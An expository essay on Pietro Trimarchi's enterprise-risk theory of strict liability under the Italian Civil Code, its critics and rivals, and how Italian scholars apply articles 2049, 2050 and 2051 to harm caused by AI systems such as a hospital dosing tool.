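# Trimarchi's enterprise-risk theory of strict liability and the Italian debate on AI liability

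## Trimarchi's 1961 book and the Italian law it set out to explain

Pietro Trimarchi (born 1934) is an Italian scholar of private law and an emeritus professor of the University of Milan. In *Rischio e responsabilità oggettiva* (1961), or "Risk and strict liability", he asked who should bear a loss that nobody caused through carelessness. Suppose a factory boiler bursts and injures a passer-by, although the owner maintained it as well as anyone could. Trimarchi argued that the factory owner should bear the loss rather than the passer-by, because a business can calculate the harm its activity regularly causes, insure against it and include it in its costs. Italian and other European lawyers now use his theory, or similar reasoning, when they ask who should pay for harm that AI systems cause.

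Under fault liability, a person pays for harm only if they caused it intentionally or carelessly; otherwise the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability (*responsabilità oggettiva*), a person pays without proof of fault. The victim still has to show harm and a causal link, and the defendant can often avoid liability by proving a fortuitous event (*caso fortuito*), an exceptional event that nobody could foresee. Presumed fault falls between the two, since the court assumes carelessness until the defendant disproves it. A boiler owner who can document perfect maintenance would avoid liability under the fault and presumed-fault rules, but not under strict liability.

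Lawyers have never agreed on what justifies strict liability. Cappelletti (2020), in *Comparative Legal Reasoning in Strict Liability*, compared the arguments lawyers make for it in England, the United States, France and Italy. He found that the weight of each argument varies between and within these countries.

### The rules in the Civil Code

Article 2043 of the Italian Civil Code of 1942 sets out a general rule of fault liability. Most of the argument over Trimarchi's book concerns the handful of special rules that follow it.

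| Article | Who pays, and for what | How that person can escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2043 | Anyone who intentionally or carelessly causes another person unjust harm | No liability unless the victim proves intent or carelessness |
| 2049 | Employers, for wrongful harm their workers do while carrying out their tasks | No escape provided |
| 2050 | Anyone who causes harm while carrying on a dangerous activity | Proof of having taken all suitable measures to avoid the harm |
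| 2051 | Whoever has a thing in their custody, for harm the thing causes | Proof of a fortuitous event |
| 2052 | The owner of an animal, or whoever is using it at the time | Proof of a fortuitous event |
| 2053 | The owner of a building, for harm from its collapse | Proof that the collapse did not come from poor upkeep or a construction defect |
| 2054 | The driver of a vehicle, and usually its owner too | Proof that the driver did everything possible to avoid the harm; no such escape for defects in construction or upkeep |

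Some of these rules clearly impose strict liability. Salanitro, in *I criteri di imputazione della responsabilità civile alla luce del quadro normativo*, treats this as settled for employers, collapsing buildings and defective vehicles. The rest are harder to classify, and Italian courts and scholars still disagree about several of them. The rules are also hard to reconcile with one another. Someone who blasts rock for a living can avoid liability by proving that they took good precautions, while the custodian of a harmless object has to prove a fortuitous event. Carlo Castronovo, a civil lawyer whom Salanitro quotes, finds it paradoxical that the rule for dangerous activities is the milder one.

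For a long time many Italian lawyers tried to explain these rules in terms of fault. They said an employer was at fault for choosing the wrong worker or supervising him badly. But article 2049 gives the employer no chance to prove that he chose and supervised well, so this fault was a fiction. It was also a fiction for the owner of a collapsing building, who pays even if he could not have known about the defect.

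### An unfinished Code

Trimarchi dropped the fiction. According to Salanitro, he began by arguing that the drafters had made no considered choice between fault and risk because they had not thought systematically enough about either. Salanitro quotes the book on "the poor coordination and the margin of indeterminacy of the rules". Trimarchi therefore wanted scholars and judges to coordinate the rules, fill the gaps and build a system that met the economic and social needs of their own day, while respecting what the legislature had laid down.

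The official report to the King on the new Code was an obstacle for Trimarchi because it could be read as evidence of a deliberate choice. He gave it little weight, arguing that it expressed only an intention, which the drafters had not turned into a rule. He was equally unimpressed by article 2050, which looks like a compromise between fault and strict liability. In another passage that Salanitro quotes, he wrote that it "seems the fruit of perplexity rather than of a considered decision".

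An interpreter who organises the rules around risk is completing the drafters' work if they never chose a basis for liability, but overruling them if they chose a basis other than risk.

Salanitro argues from Trimarchi's own reading of the Code that the legislature knowingly declined to make businesses liable for all the harm they cause. Trimarchi noticed that articles 2050 and 2051 could fit together on the model of article 2054, with a milder rule for things under human control and a stricter one for things that have escaped it. He disliked the result, because a firm would be liable under the milder rule if its dynamite did damage during a planned explosion but under the stricter one if the dynamite went off by accident. He blamed this on piecemeal legislation. Salanitro replies that the rules follow a common pattern, which he takes as evidence that the legislature chose them deliberately.

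The pattern is decent evidence of design, though drafters can also repeat a compromise without thinking it through. The report is stronger evidence. Castronovo and Cesare Salvi, neither of whom favoured fault liability, both concluded that the rule on dangerous activities falls short of full strict liability, and Castronovo relied expressly on the legislature's intent. Trimarchi's claim that nobody made a decision looks weak, at least for article 2050. It is much stronger for the Code as a whole, where no single idea obviously connects the rules on employers, animals and falling masonry.

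Trimarchi still needed an idea of his own to connect them. Other writers had already offered several, and Degl'Innocenti's *Rischio di impresa e responsabilità civile* (2013) lists the main ones: the person liable should be whoever takes the profit, creates the danger, is richer, or has insurance. Trimarchi rejected the appeal to wealth. In a passage that Giuseppe Bellantuono quotes in Bellantuono and Izzo's conference volume, *Il contributo di Pietro Trimarchi all'analisi economica del diritto* (2022), he objected to setting damages by the parties' means. He wrote that a society that wants to reduce inequality should do so systematically, and that leaving it to the chance of who injures whom amounts to "compulsory charity". He settled on enterprise risk, the harm to others that an organised economic activity can be expected to cause over time, and left the ordinary acts of daily life to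 fault liability.

### Where the idea came from

Trimarchi was in his twenties when the book appeared, and he had already published most of its central idea. Parisi's *Laudatio* (2007) traces the book to two articles from 1959. Parisi gave the speech when the European Association of Law and Economics made Trimarchi its first honorary member.

One article dealt with employers' liability for their workers, and Trimarchi subtitled it a contribution to a theory of enterprise risk. According to Parisi, he argued that the owner of a business faces the same risks constantly and so is well placed to calculate them. The owner can then insure, or change, replace or give up the risky activity. The other article dealt with the fortuitous event as a limit on liability for things. Trimarchi proposed that the rules on things should develop in parallel with the rules on employers, so that liability would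 fall on whoever could best predict and control the risk. By 1959, then, he had a reason for strict liability and an account of its limits, and the book extended both to the rest of the Code.

Other people had been thinking along these lines for decades. At the end of the nineteenth century the Italian "legal socialists" had already proposed risk as the basis of liability without fault. Degl'Innocenti says that they met strong resistance, essentially in the interest of businesses, which enjoyed a kind of immunity under the fault rule. She also cites several foreign works alongside Trimarchi's argument:

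- Rudolf Müller-Erzbach's German article of 1910 on liability for dangers and the bearing of risk
- William O. Douglas's article of 1929 on employers' liability and the "administration of risk"
- Fleming James's article of the late 1940s on how liability insurance changes accident law
- Albert Ehrenzweig's book *Negligence Without Fault* (1951), which he wrote in California

Trimarchi's work does resemble that of these writers, and Douglas wrote about the same subject with which Trimarchi began. However, Degl'Innocenti cites them as parallels and does not say that Trimarchi took any particular argument from them. The parallels show that the elements of his theory were available in German and English before 1959, but not which of them he used or how much.

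### Trimarchi and Calabresi

Trimarchi is usually compared with Guido Calabresi, the Yale law professor who helped found the economic analysis of law. Calabresi's first article on the subject, "Some Thoughts on Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts", came out in March 1961, a few months before Trimarchi's book. Parisi reports that Calabresi considered the two works independent and strikingly similar. Calabresi came across Trimarchi's 1959 article on employers only after he had read the book, and he thought this was lucky. He told Parisi that if he had seen the article earlier, he would probably have written something different in 1961, or nothing at all.

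The dates support Calabresi's account, though it comes from a speech in Trimarchi's honour and such speeches tend to be generous. Calabresi also had nothing to gain by sharing the credit. Trimarchi could not have taken his main idea from an article that appeared two years after he had published it. Calabresi wrote that article in the 1950s while still a student, according to the *Foreword* (2014) to a journal issue on his work. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, also describe Trimarchi's research as independent.

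Degl'Innocenti instead traces the theory of enterprise risk to common-law countries, where supporters of economic analysis developed it for employers' liability and defective products. She says it gained ground in Italian scholarship from the 1970s, and contrasts it with the prevailing continental approach of reinterpreting the existing Code provisions.

That contrast does not fit Trimarchi, who in 1961 was himself reading the existing Code provisions in a new way. Degl'Innocenti herself relies on his book for the core of the theory. Her dates fit the period when the theory gained a following, since Italian lawyers took up economic analysis in some numbers only after the American work had become famous, but they fit the origin of the idea less well. Trimarchi had forerunners in America and Germany, but he did not import his theory from the American school of law and economics, which barely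 existed when he wrote.

Calabresi and Trimarchi also had different aims. Calabresi wanted to know which liability rules would minimize the total cost of accidents, including the costs of preventing them, spreading the losses and running the courts. He was free to recommend new law, whereas Trimarchi was interpreting an existing Code. Bellantuono describes Trimarchi's main aim in these years as finding economic concepts to support his new interpretation of the Italian rules. Mario Barcellona, in the same volume, argues that Trimarchi's theories go beyond the economic analysis of law, although other scholars sometimes classify them that way. In Barcellona's view, Trimarchi was drawing out a concern with calculation and efficiency that modern private law, as the law of a market economy, already contained.

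### A slow reception in Italy

Pardolesi and Bellantuono (1998), in *Law and Economics in Italy*, call the book pathbreaking but say that it prompted no immediate reaction. Systematic research and teaching in the economic analysis of law began in Italy only in the late 1970s and remained mostly at the margins of the profession. Enrico Al Mureden likewise writes, in his preface to the 2015 reprint of Calabresi's *Costo degli incidenti e responsabilità civile*, that Trimarchi's study remained isolated for a long time. When the Italian translation of Calabresi's book first appeared in 1975, Calabresi expected most Italian lawyers and economists to find it strange.

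Pardolesi and Bellantuono offer several explanations. Many lawyers regarded efficiency as a politically loaded standard that neglected the distribution of wealth. They tended to equate law and economics with Richard Posner and the Chicago school, and some thought an American method useless in a country with a civil code. Others saw no point in learning economics if it led to the same answers as ordinary legal reasoning. Italian economists were little help, because they worked mostly in the post-Keynesian tradition, while law and economics had grown out of neoclassical theory. Law faculties normally taught only one course in economics, so lawyers had to learn the method before they could judge its value.

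Pardolesi and Bellantuono, who advocate the method, treat most of the resistance as misunderstanding. This is fair as far as economics goes, but it does not account for the civil lawyers who read Trimarchi closely and objected on legal grounds. Salanitro discusses three of them. Stefano Rodotà wrote in 1964 that risk merely described features that different cases had in common and had no special significance for the system. Renato Scognamiglio complained in 1968 that Trimarchi had taken what might be the indirect reason behind some rules and used it to supplement them beyond their wording. Castronovo, at the end of the 1970s, called the result an "alternative use" of provisions that their drafters had conceived quite differently.

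Ignorance of economics does not easily explain Castronovo's criticism of Trimarchi, since he drew openly on Calabresi in his own work on defective products. He also agreed with Trimarchi that the Code was inadequate for an advanced industrial society. But he objected that Trimarchi cared more about whether his reading was desirable than about whether it was compatible with the Code. Castronovo sought authority in the Constitution, whose principle of solidarity ranks above the Code, so he did not have to pretend that the drafters of 1942 had left the question open. Salanitro finds Scognamiglio's criticism too harsh and still regards Trimarchi's book, after sixty years, as the most systematic attempt to build a strict-liability model out of the Italian rules. But he accepts its underlying point that the drafters did not write those rules for such a model.

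In a 1980 essay, which Bellantuono summarises, Trimarchi deplored Italian legal culture's widespread hostility to economic theory and its habit of reducing law to disputes over who gets what. By 1987 he saw significant signs of change.

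## How strict liability turns enterprise risk into a business cost

Trimarchi's argument starts from the regularity of business accidents. A company with five hundred vans, unlike a man with one, will injure a fairly steady number of people every year, however carefully it chooses its drivers. It can estimate that number from past accidents and multiply it by the average loss. Its enterprise risk is therefore calculable, and it can budget for the expected annual cost as it does for fuel or repairs.

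A company has little reason to count the cost of the harm it causes while other people bear it. As Degl'Innocenti explains, Trimarchi saw the choice of what to produce and how to produce it as a comparison between the value a business uses up and the value it creates. Owners count labour, materials and wear on machines because they pay for them. If they do not pay for the harm they do to strangers, some firms will make a profit while destroying more value than they produce, and will survive only because the public covers part of their costs.

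Strict liability makes the owner of a business pay for the accidents the business causes. Insurance, or money set aside, turns these irregular losses into a regular expense. The owner can then change his methods to reduce the expense, raise his prices to cover it, or stop the activity if customers will not pay enough.

Prevention matters to this argument because damages do not undo an accident. Carassale, in *Il contratto di assicurazione della responsabilità civile*, cites Trimarchi's point that compensation only moves a loss from the person who suffered it to the person who pays. Roppo (2018), in *Pensieri sparsi sulla responsabilità civile (in margine al libro di Pietro Trimarchi)*, remembers hearing much the same in Trimarchi's lectures in the 1960s. According to Roppo, most Italian scholars regard strict liability as a way to compensate victims and leave prevention to fault liability.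 Trimarchi thought strict liability also prevented harm.

### A factory example

Suppose a factory has revenue of €1,000,000 a year and ordinary costs of €900,000. Its accidents cost other people an expected €150,000 a year. Redesigning the plant would cost the owner €40,000 a year and reduce the expected harm to €30,000 a year.

| Per year | Existing plant | Redesigned plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
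| Revenue | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Ordinary costs, including any redesign | €900,000 | €940,000 |
| Expected harm to others | €150,000 | €30,000 |
| Gain or loss to society | –€50,000 | +€30,000 |
| Owner's result if he pays for no harm | +€100,000 | +€60,000 |
| Owner's result under strict liability | –€50,000 | +€30,000 |

Under strict liability, an owner spends €40,000 to redesign his plant because doing so saves him €120,000 in damages. If he did not have to pay for the harm, the redesign would save him nothing, and he would keep the existing plant.

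Fault liability may change nothing here. Suppose the courts ask only whether the owner took reasonable care with the plant he has. He services the machines, trains the staff and keeps the safety guards in place, so he is not at fault and pays nothing. He goes on earning €100,000 while society loses €50,000.

A court could in theory find the owner careless for not redesigning, since €40,000 would have prevented €120,000 of harm. But the victim would have to prove that a better design existed and what it cost, and the owner is far more likely to have that information. If nobody has invented the design yet, the victim has no better design to cite. Parisi draws a similar contrast within Trimarchi's theory between a rule that requires reasonable precautions, which takes the existing system of production as given, and full strict liability, which can force a firm to redesign or close and gives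 it a reason to develop safer technology.

The owner should redesign the plant only if the work costs less than the harm it prevents. At €130,000 a year it would cost more, so he would do better to keep the old plant and compensate the victims. He would then have to close or raise his prices by about 5 per cent, which would let him break even if he kept his customers.

The argument also depends on victims recovering their losses. If they recover less than a third, because many never sue or cannot prove the cause, the redesign saves the owner less than the €40,000 it costs, so he will not carry it out.

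Locatello (2022), in *La responsabilità per attività (d'impresa) pericolosa*, mentions another objection, from an earlier critic, Truglio, that strict liability will drive out socially loss-making firms only if markets are fully competitive. This affects whether firms close more than whether they redesign, since even a factory with no competitors is €80,000 better off if it redesigns.

### Why the person who controls the risk should pay

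In a passage that Salanitro quotes from the 1961 book, Trimarchi places liability on whoever has "control of the general conditions of risk" and can turn the risk into a cost. In a factory, those conditions include the age of the machines, the speed of the line, the length of the shifts and the number of staff. A machine operator controls only his own actions. Holding him liable might make him more careful, but he cannot replace the machine or shorten the shift.

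Employees' mistakes are therefore the central case. Any employer knows that some employees will be careless, and Trimarchi treated this as part of the risk a business brings into society. According to Degl'Innocenti, the employer pays even if he had forbidden the act or the worker caused the harm on purpose while carrying out his duties.

The test is harder to apply when a business works through contractors or satellite companies. In Bellantuono and Izzo's volume, Bellantuono notes that Trimarchi applies it to thirteen such situations in the 2019 edition of his later book, *La responsabilità civile*, asking in each who can act effectively on the risk and turn it into a cost. Bellantuono suggests that if courts applied strict liability without these criteria, firms might choose unsuitable forms of organisation just to avoid liability. He proposes empirical research on the question but reports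 no results, so his suggestion rests on economic reasoning.

### What insurance does

Trimarchi believed that lawyers should always consider a liability rule together with insurance against the risk. Insurance makes the cost regular, so the owner can plan for it. If an insurer adds 10 per cent to the expected harm for its own expenses, the factory pays a premium of €165,000 a year before the redesign and €33,000 afterwards. The difference gives the owner a reason to redesign.

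This works only if the premium varies with the risk. If the insurer charges every factory in the trade the same amount, the redesign costs €40,000 and saves nothing. Degl'Innocenti raises the related concern that widespread liability insurance weakens deterrence, because insured people feel freer to take risks. Trimarchi's theory therefore depends on insurers being able to tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one.

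Some writers argued that a person should pay because he had insurance. Trimarchi rejected this argument and the similar one from wealth. Carassale explains that Trimarchi wanted the law to decide in advance who should prepare to bear a loss, rather than have a court find out afterwards who was insured. If insurance were itself a reason for liability, a careful person who bought cover would become liable for harm that his uninsured neighbour could cause without having to pay. In Trimarchi's theory, the factory owner is liable because he controls the risk and can calculate it, and this liability leads him to buy insurance.

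### The rival theories of profit and danger

An older theory, which still has many supporters, holds that whoever benefits from a thing should bear its burdens. Trimarchi objected that "profit" is too vague to identify one person. A factory's shareholders profit from it, and so do its landlord, bank and customers. In a passage that Locatello quotes from the 2019 edition, Trimarchi describes those who profit as a group of people who take part in some way in the economic process. A court must still decide which of them should pay, and it can reach a more definite answer by asking who has control.

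Marco Comporti instead proposed danger as the basis for liability in *Esposizione al pericolo e responsabilità civile* (1965). He defined danger as a serious probability of considerable harm to others, as opposed to the mere possibility of harm. Comporti argued that people who expose others to danger should pay, whether or not they could have avoided the particular accident, because society needs protection from danger.

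Comporti drew support from several parts of the law. Article 2050 treats dangerous activities more strictly than the general fault rule does. The rules on collapsing buildings and defective vehicles deal with old and obvious threats to public safety. He could also cite a 1962 nuclear energy statute, passed after Trimarchi's book, which imposed strict liability on an exceptionally dangerous industry.

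Trimarchi's and Comporti's theories give different answers when a business is safe or a private activity is dangerous. A chain of bookshops is not dangerous, but with enough shops it can predict roughly how many customers will trip over a box each year. Trimarchi's theory makes it strictly liable for those falls, and Comporti's does not. A man who hunts on Sundays does something dangerous, but he has no business accounts in which to enter the risk as a cost. Comporti thought it absurd to treat the safer activity more harshly. Trimarchi's theory partly answers this objection, since a safe business causes little harm and so pays little in damages, but the hunter's victim still has to prove fault.

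Comporti's theory also fits other parts of the Code badly. Salanitro points out that article 2050 is mild, which is awkward for a theory that bases strict liability on danger. To reduce the conflict, Comporti had to confine article 2051 to dangerous things, although it covers things in general. Locatello adds that danger cannot explain why employers pay for their workers' mistakes, the case that Trimarchi's theory explains best.

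### Where strict liability stops

Trimarchi limited strict liability to risks that are large enough to matter and that arise from an activity with some continuity and organisation. If nobody can foresee a type of accident, nobody can insure against it or change their methods to prevent it, so liability gives nobody a useful incentive.

Trimarchi interpreted the fortuitous event as one outside the risk typical of the activity. Factories with boilers can expect some to burst, so an explosion is not fortuitous merely because nobody could have predicted it on that day. An explosion caused by a meteorite would be fortuitous. Where an activity carries no appreciable risk, Trimarchi accepted proof of due care as proof of a fortuitous event. Salanitro finds it convincing that the defence should vary in this way, but he doubts that organisation is the right dividing line and suggests that the stricter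 version might suit dangerous activities better.

The Code does not always match this limit. Trimarchi gave the example of a man with a weak heart who dies of fright when a cornice falls from a building. Such a death may lie outside the typical risk of owning a building, yet article 2053 contains no defence of fortuitous event if a defect caused the fall.

Article 2050 creates a different difficulty, because it accepts suitable precautions as a defence. Trimarchi called this strict liability for "avoidable risk". According to Locatello, he thought it would press firms to adopt the best safety measures technology allows, but not to search for better ones. If the factory in the example came under article 2050 and already had every available safety device, its neighbours would bear the remaining harm. Trimarchi admitted that this limit was hard to reconcile with his principle that a business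 should cover all the risk typical of it. He also seems to have wavered on whether to classify article 2050 as strict liability. Castronovo noticed that a 1970 encyclopaedia entry by Trimarchi left it out of the cases of strict liability.

Trimarchi called the ordinary acts of living "biological" activities and left them to fault liability. A person crossing the street or cooking dinner does not weigh revenue against costs, so adding the cost of accidents would not lead him to reorganise anything. Roppo traces the distinction between economic and biological activities to two earlier Italian jurists, Giovanni Pacchioni and Giacomo Venezian.

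Trimarchi also had an insurance argument against making everyone pay for all the harm they cause. As Degl'Innocenti reports it, ordinary people would have to insure against injuring strangers, and they would buy too much or too little cover because they cannot judge the size of that risk. Insurers would also pay strangers more slowly and less generously than they pay their own customers. For everyday accidents, it is better for people to insure against their own losses.

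### How Trimarchi classified the articles

Trimarchi treated articles 2049 and 2051 as the backbone of a system of strict liability and arranged the others around them.

| Article | Trimarchi's classification | Connection with enterprise risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2043, general rule | Fault liability | Covers unlawful risks and the ordinary acts of living |
| 2049, employers | Strict liability | Workers' mistakes are part of the risk of the business |
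| 2050, dangerous activities | Strict liability for avoidable risk only | Presses firms to use the safety measures that exist |
| 2051, things in custody | Strict liability up to the fortuitous event | The custodian controls the conditions of risk |
| 2052, animals | Strict liability up to the fortuitous event | The owner or regular user controls the animal |
| 2053, collapsing buildings | Strict liability for defects | Clear for a factory building, much less so for a family home |
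| 2054, vehicles | A milder rule for driving, strict liability for defects | Supplies the model for combining articles 2050 and 2051 |

Trimarchi found the same idea outside these articles. The laws on mining and on ground damage by aircraft made operators pay even when they were not at fault. Under article 844, a judge can award compensation to a landowner who has to put up with a neighbour's fumes or noise for the sake of production. The neighbour may continue but has to pay, which fits his view that strict liability puts a price on a lawful risk.

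Article 2049 is central to Trimarchi's theory but doesn't fit it neatly, because it makes employers pay for their workers' wrongful acts. Under a pure theory of enterprise risk, it wouldn't matter whether the worker had done anything wrong. Salanitro cites another civil lawyer, Pier Giuseppe Monateri, who found two approaches in the courts. If the worker who caused the harm is known, the employer pays only when the worker is also liable, but if nobody can tell which worker caused it, the employer pays anyway. The second approach is closer to Trimarchi's theory, but Salanitro thinks it may rest on a principle that has little to do with article 2049.

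### Objections and replies

Enterprise risk differs from the ordinary risk of running a business, which is that the firm will fail to cover its costs. The firm's owners already bear that ordinary risk, but the €150,000 of harm in the factory example falls on other people unless a liability rule shifts the cost to the firm. Some critics' objection that "enterprise risk" has no legal meaning of its own and only renames ordinary business risk is therefore weak. A related complaint, which Degl'Innocenti also reports, is that the concept is so broad that it leaves hard cases to the judge's discretion. This complaint is more serious because "organised", "typical" and "appreciable" are all matters of degree.

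Scognamiglio, reviewing the book in 1964, argued that it had reintroduced fault under another name. He reasoned that if liability is meant to press people to prevent harm, they pay because they failed to prevent it. But the redesigned factory still pays for the last €30,000 of harm. Nobody expects it to prevent that harm, and it pays because the harm is a cost of production.

Salanitro's criticism of the distinction between economic and biological activities is harder to answer. He says that, as Trimarchi applies it, it tends to become a distinction between organised and unorganised activities. Driving and hunting are biological activities for most people, yet the Code gives driving a special rule very like the one for dangerous activities. Trimarchi could distinguish activities by their organisation instead without losing much. His argument requires that whoever runs an activity can estimate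 its accidents, insure against them and change its procedures, and a charity hospital can do this even though it does not seek profit.

Salanitro also objects that liability for things and animals does not require a business. Article 2052 applies to the owner of a family dog, and article 2053 to someone who has inherited his parents' house. Trimarchi had addressed this in 1961 by excluding strict liability for things that form a natural and necessary part of our surroundings, but that exclusion hardly covers a family dog. Locatello doubts that strict liability leads pet owners to rationalise their activity, except perhaps by buying insurance. He suspects that some of these rules exist mainly to help victims find someone to sue. In 2020 Italy's highest court applied article 2052 to damage by wild animals, which Trimarchi had left to fault liability.

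Trimarchi returned to the subject in *La responsabilità civile*. Salanitro describes the 2021 edition as a reorganisation of the earlier theses, which suggests that Trimarchi had not abandoned them. The 2019 edition, as Locatello presents it, meets some of the objections. It requires a minimum of organisation and continuity, which is close to Salanitro's version of the distinction. It bases liability for animals on control, not profit, but this does not explain why a pet owner should be treated like a business.

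The 2019 edition justifies a vehicle owner's liability for defects on the grounds that a victim can find him quickly in the vehicle register and that the law requires him to carry insurance. This is consistent with Trimarchi's view that the law should decide in advance who must prepare for a loss. But it concerns getting victims paid, and would apply equally to owners who run no business. Locatello takes this justification as evidence that enterprise risk cannot explain every rule of strict liability in the Code. He finds no comparable explanation in the book for the liability of a collapsing house's owner.

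## Applying the theory to AI under the Italian Civil Code

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend drug doses, and a doctor follows a recommendation that injures a patient. The doctor had good reason to follow it, the hospital had tested the system and trained its staff, and the producer had followed good practice. Nobody can reconstruct why the system recommended that dose. Because nobody was careless, the patient bears the loss under fault liability.

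Trimarchi's reasoning favours holding the hospital liable instead. As the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own activity, the hospital decides which system to buy, which patients to use it on and how much time to give doctors to check the results. If the system makes 100,000 recommendations a year and one in 20,000 causes a serious injury, the hospital can expect about five such injuries a year. It can budget for them, insure against them or change systems without knowing why any one of them happened, whereas the patient can at most insure herself.

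The producer controls other parts of the risk, such as the training data, so the same reasoning can make it liable too. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro (2020), in *Le intelligenze artificiali tra responsabilità civile e sicurezza sociale*, begins by noting that the algorithm's designer, whoever trained it, the manufacturer and the user may all share responsibility. Under article 2055 of the Code, a victim can claim the whole loss from any liable party, and the liable parties then divide it among themselves. He considers this essential for AI, because otherwise each of them could avoid paying by blaming the others.

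### Unknown causes in hospital cases

A patient usually has a contract with the hospital, which affects what she must prove. Under a 2017 law on medical liability, hospitals are liable to patients for breach of contract, while individual doctors are generally liable only for fault. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro reads the law as making the hospital a strictly liable enterprise that must pay for its staff's mistakes and for the failures of its machines, including AI systems.

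Since 2017, the Third Civil Section of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, has instead required patients to prove both negligent conduct and the causal link. In every decision that Procida Mirabelli di Lauro examined, the cause remained unknown and the patient bore the loss.

Roberto Pardolesi, a critic of these decisions, draws on Trimarchi's 1970 article about contract to argue that the hospital should bear the risk of unknown causes. His argument is not about AI, but it suits the example well because the hospital keeps the records and runs the equipment.

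It also goes further than strict liability. The patient may be unable to show why the system recommended the dose, or that the dose, and not her illness, injured her. Strict liability solves only the first problem, because it still requires a causal link between the system and the injury. The second problem depends on who must prove causation.

If the patient can prove that the dose injured her, she needs a rule that does not also require her to identify a mistake. Italian scholars have proposed applying articles 2049, 2050 and 2051.

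### Article 2049: treating the system like an employee

Crudeli, in *Sistemi di intelligenza artificiale autonomi e responsabilità datoriale*, proposes that employers should be liable under article 2049 for robots that learn from experience and injure the people working beside them, as they are for their workers. Courts no longer require an employment contract for this liability. According to a decision he quotes, it is enough that the wrongdoers were working within the business, even temporarily, and under its supervision. A dosing system that a hospital uses every day is at least as much a part of the organisation as a temporary worker.

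But article 2049 covers the wrongful acts of workers. The decision Crudeli quotes extends the article to more kinds of working relationship, but it still requires a human wrongdoer, as it concerns "persons" who have done wrong. Crudeli rejects article 2047, on harm by people who lack mental capacity, because it applies only to human conduct, and the same objection seems to apply to his own proposal.

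The nearest support for extending employer liability to AI comes from decisions that hold an employer liable when nobody can tell which worker caused the harm, but those cases also involved human workers.

Even if a court accepted the comparison, it would have to decide what counts as a wrongful act by software. It could judge the software by what a competent doctor would have prescribed. The patient would then win if the dose was plainly excessive, but she would again have to prove that a person or the software fell below a standard of care.

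Procida Mirabelli di Lauro makes a similar objection to the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who would give software agents partial legal capacity and make their users strictly liable for the agents' unlawful behaviour. Under Teubner's scheme, the victim would have to prove that the algorithm behaved unlawfully, a burden Procida Mirabelli di Lauro calls "diabolical". He accepts that article 2049 would suit the scheme better than the equivalent German rule, which lets a careful employer escape liability. But he thinks Italian law does not need the fiction of partial legal capacity, since it already has rules on liability for dangerous activities and for damage caused by things.

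Treating software as a separate person can also help the deployer. Bonamini (2026), in *Criteri di rischio e regole di responsabilità nell'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale*, describes a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

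### Article 2050: AI as a dangerous activity

Procida Mirabelli di Lauro prefers article 2050 where the use of AI is dangerous. The article concerns a continuing activity, so it suits a system that keeps changing in use. He notes that experts advising the Italian government wrote in 2019 that new liability laws did not seem necessary because article 2050 could apply. Earlier Italian data-protection rules also referred to article 2050, which suggests that an activity can be dangerous in the legal sense without threatening anyone physically.

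Mario Barcellona goes further and applies the article to all the specific risks of using AI. According to Bonamini, he relies on four features of AI systems: they operate in a standardised way, they largely escape human control, their outputs are immediate and irreversible, and they can keep changing as they learn. The hospital's system has only some of these features, because a doctor can reject a recommendation before it reaches the patient.

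Crudeli objects that not everything an AI system does is dangerous. He agrees with another labour lawyer, Valerio Maio, that the danger should lie in the activity the robot is used for, not in the robot itself. This test is sensible, and the patient's claim might still meet it. Courts have already applied article 2050 to some medical and pharmaceutical activities, so giving powerful drugs could count as dangerous whether a doctor or a computer chose the dose.

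Bonamini would instead start from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk. He would generally apply article 2050 to high-risk systems and leave those with minimal risk to fault liability. This would make the law more predictable, but the AI Act's high-risk category covers threats to fundamental rights as well as accidents. It includes systems for selecting job applicants, for example, so it is only a rough guide to whether an activity is dangerous under the Code.

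De Mari Casareto dal Verme (2024), in *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità civile*, writes that AI brings some accidents that nobody can eliminate and that may even be "normal". He takes the idea of normal accidents from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, but his claim is close to Trimarchi's starting point. He does not conclude that AI is always a dangerous activity. According to Bonamini, he criticises the proposals to apply article 2050 but accepts that a court might compare the Code's idea of danger with the AI Act's high-risk category in a particular case.

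If article 2050 applies, the hospital can escape liability by proving that it took all suitable measures to avoid the harm. Courts have usually described this as presumed fault, and in 2003 the Court of Cassation expressly treated the article as fault-based. But Bonamini cites two 2025 decisions in which the same court called it strict liability, one of them on injury from a flu vaccine.

The proof that courts accept matters more to the patient than the label. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro quotes Pier Giuseppe Monateri's finding that judges often treat the accident itself as evidence that the precautions were insufficient. In practice, they release the defendant only if something else broke the causal chain. The hospital in the example would then have to pay.

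It would probably not have to pay under Trimarchi's own reading, which limits the article to avoidable risk, even though the principle of enterprise risk favours the patient here.

The case for presumed fault rests first on the wording, which makes the defence depend on what the defendant did. The official report on the Code also supports it. The report deliberately adopts a middle course and rejects liability based purely on causation as "unjust, antisocial and anti-economic", for fear that it would discourage useful enterprise. Hospitals could make the same argument about AI. If they must pay damages however careful they are, some may decline to use systems that would have helped more patients than they harmed.

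Trimarchi would answer that a hospital should count those injuries among its costs before deciding whether the system is worthwhile. But a hospital may pay for the injuries without receiving the full benefit of the lives the system saves. Strict liability could then discourage hospitals from using even a system that is good for patients overall.

According to Bonamini, Antonio Albanese would rely on ordinary fault even for many high-risk systems. A provider (the AI Act's term for a firm that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name) would be at fault if it neglected the risk management that the Act requires. This would help many victims, but not the patient in the example, because nobody in that case neglected anything.

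### Article 2051: the hospital as custodian

In judgment no. 20943 of 2022, the joint chambers of the Court of Cassation, which resolve important or disputed questions of law, treated liability under article 2051 as strict. If the hospital has custody of its AI system, only a fortuitous event would free the hospital from liability, and proof of careful testing and supervision would not be enough.

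Procida Mirabelli di Lauro argues that a system that acts by itself can be a thing in custody, because courts developed this kind of liability largely for things with a force of their own. He traces the Italian article to French law, where in 1896 the Court of Cassation held a tugboat owner liable for a boiler explosion. The owner could not escape liability by blaming the builder or by showing that the defect was hidden. Italian judges later spoke of a thing's "intrinsic dynamism", and Procida Mirabelli di Lauro thinks the phrase fits self-learning software.

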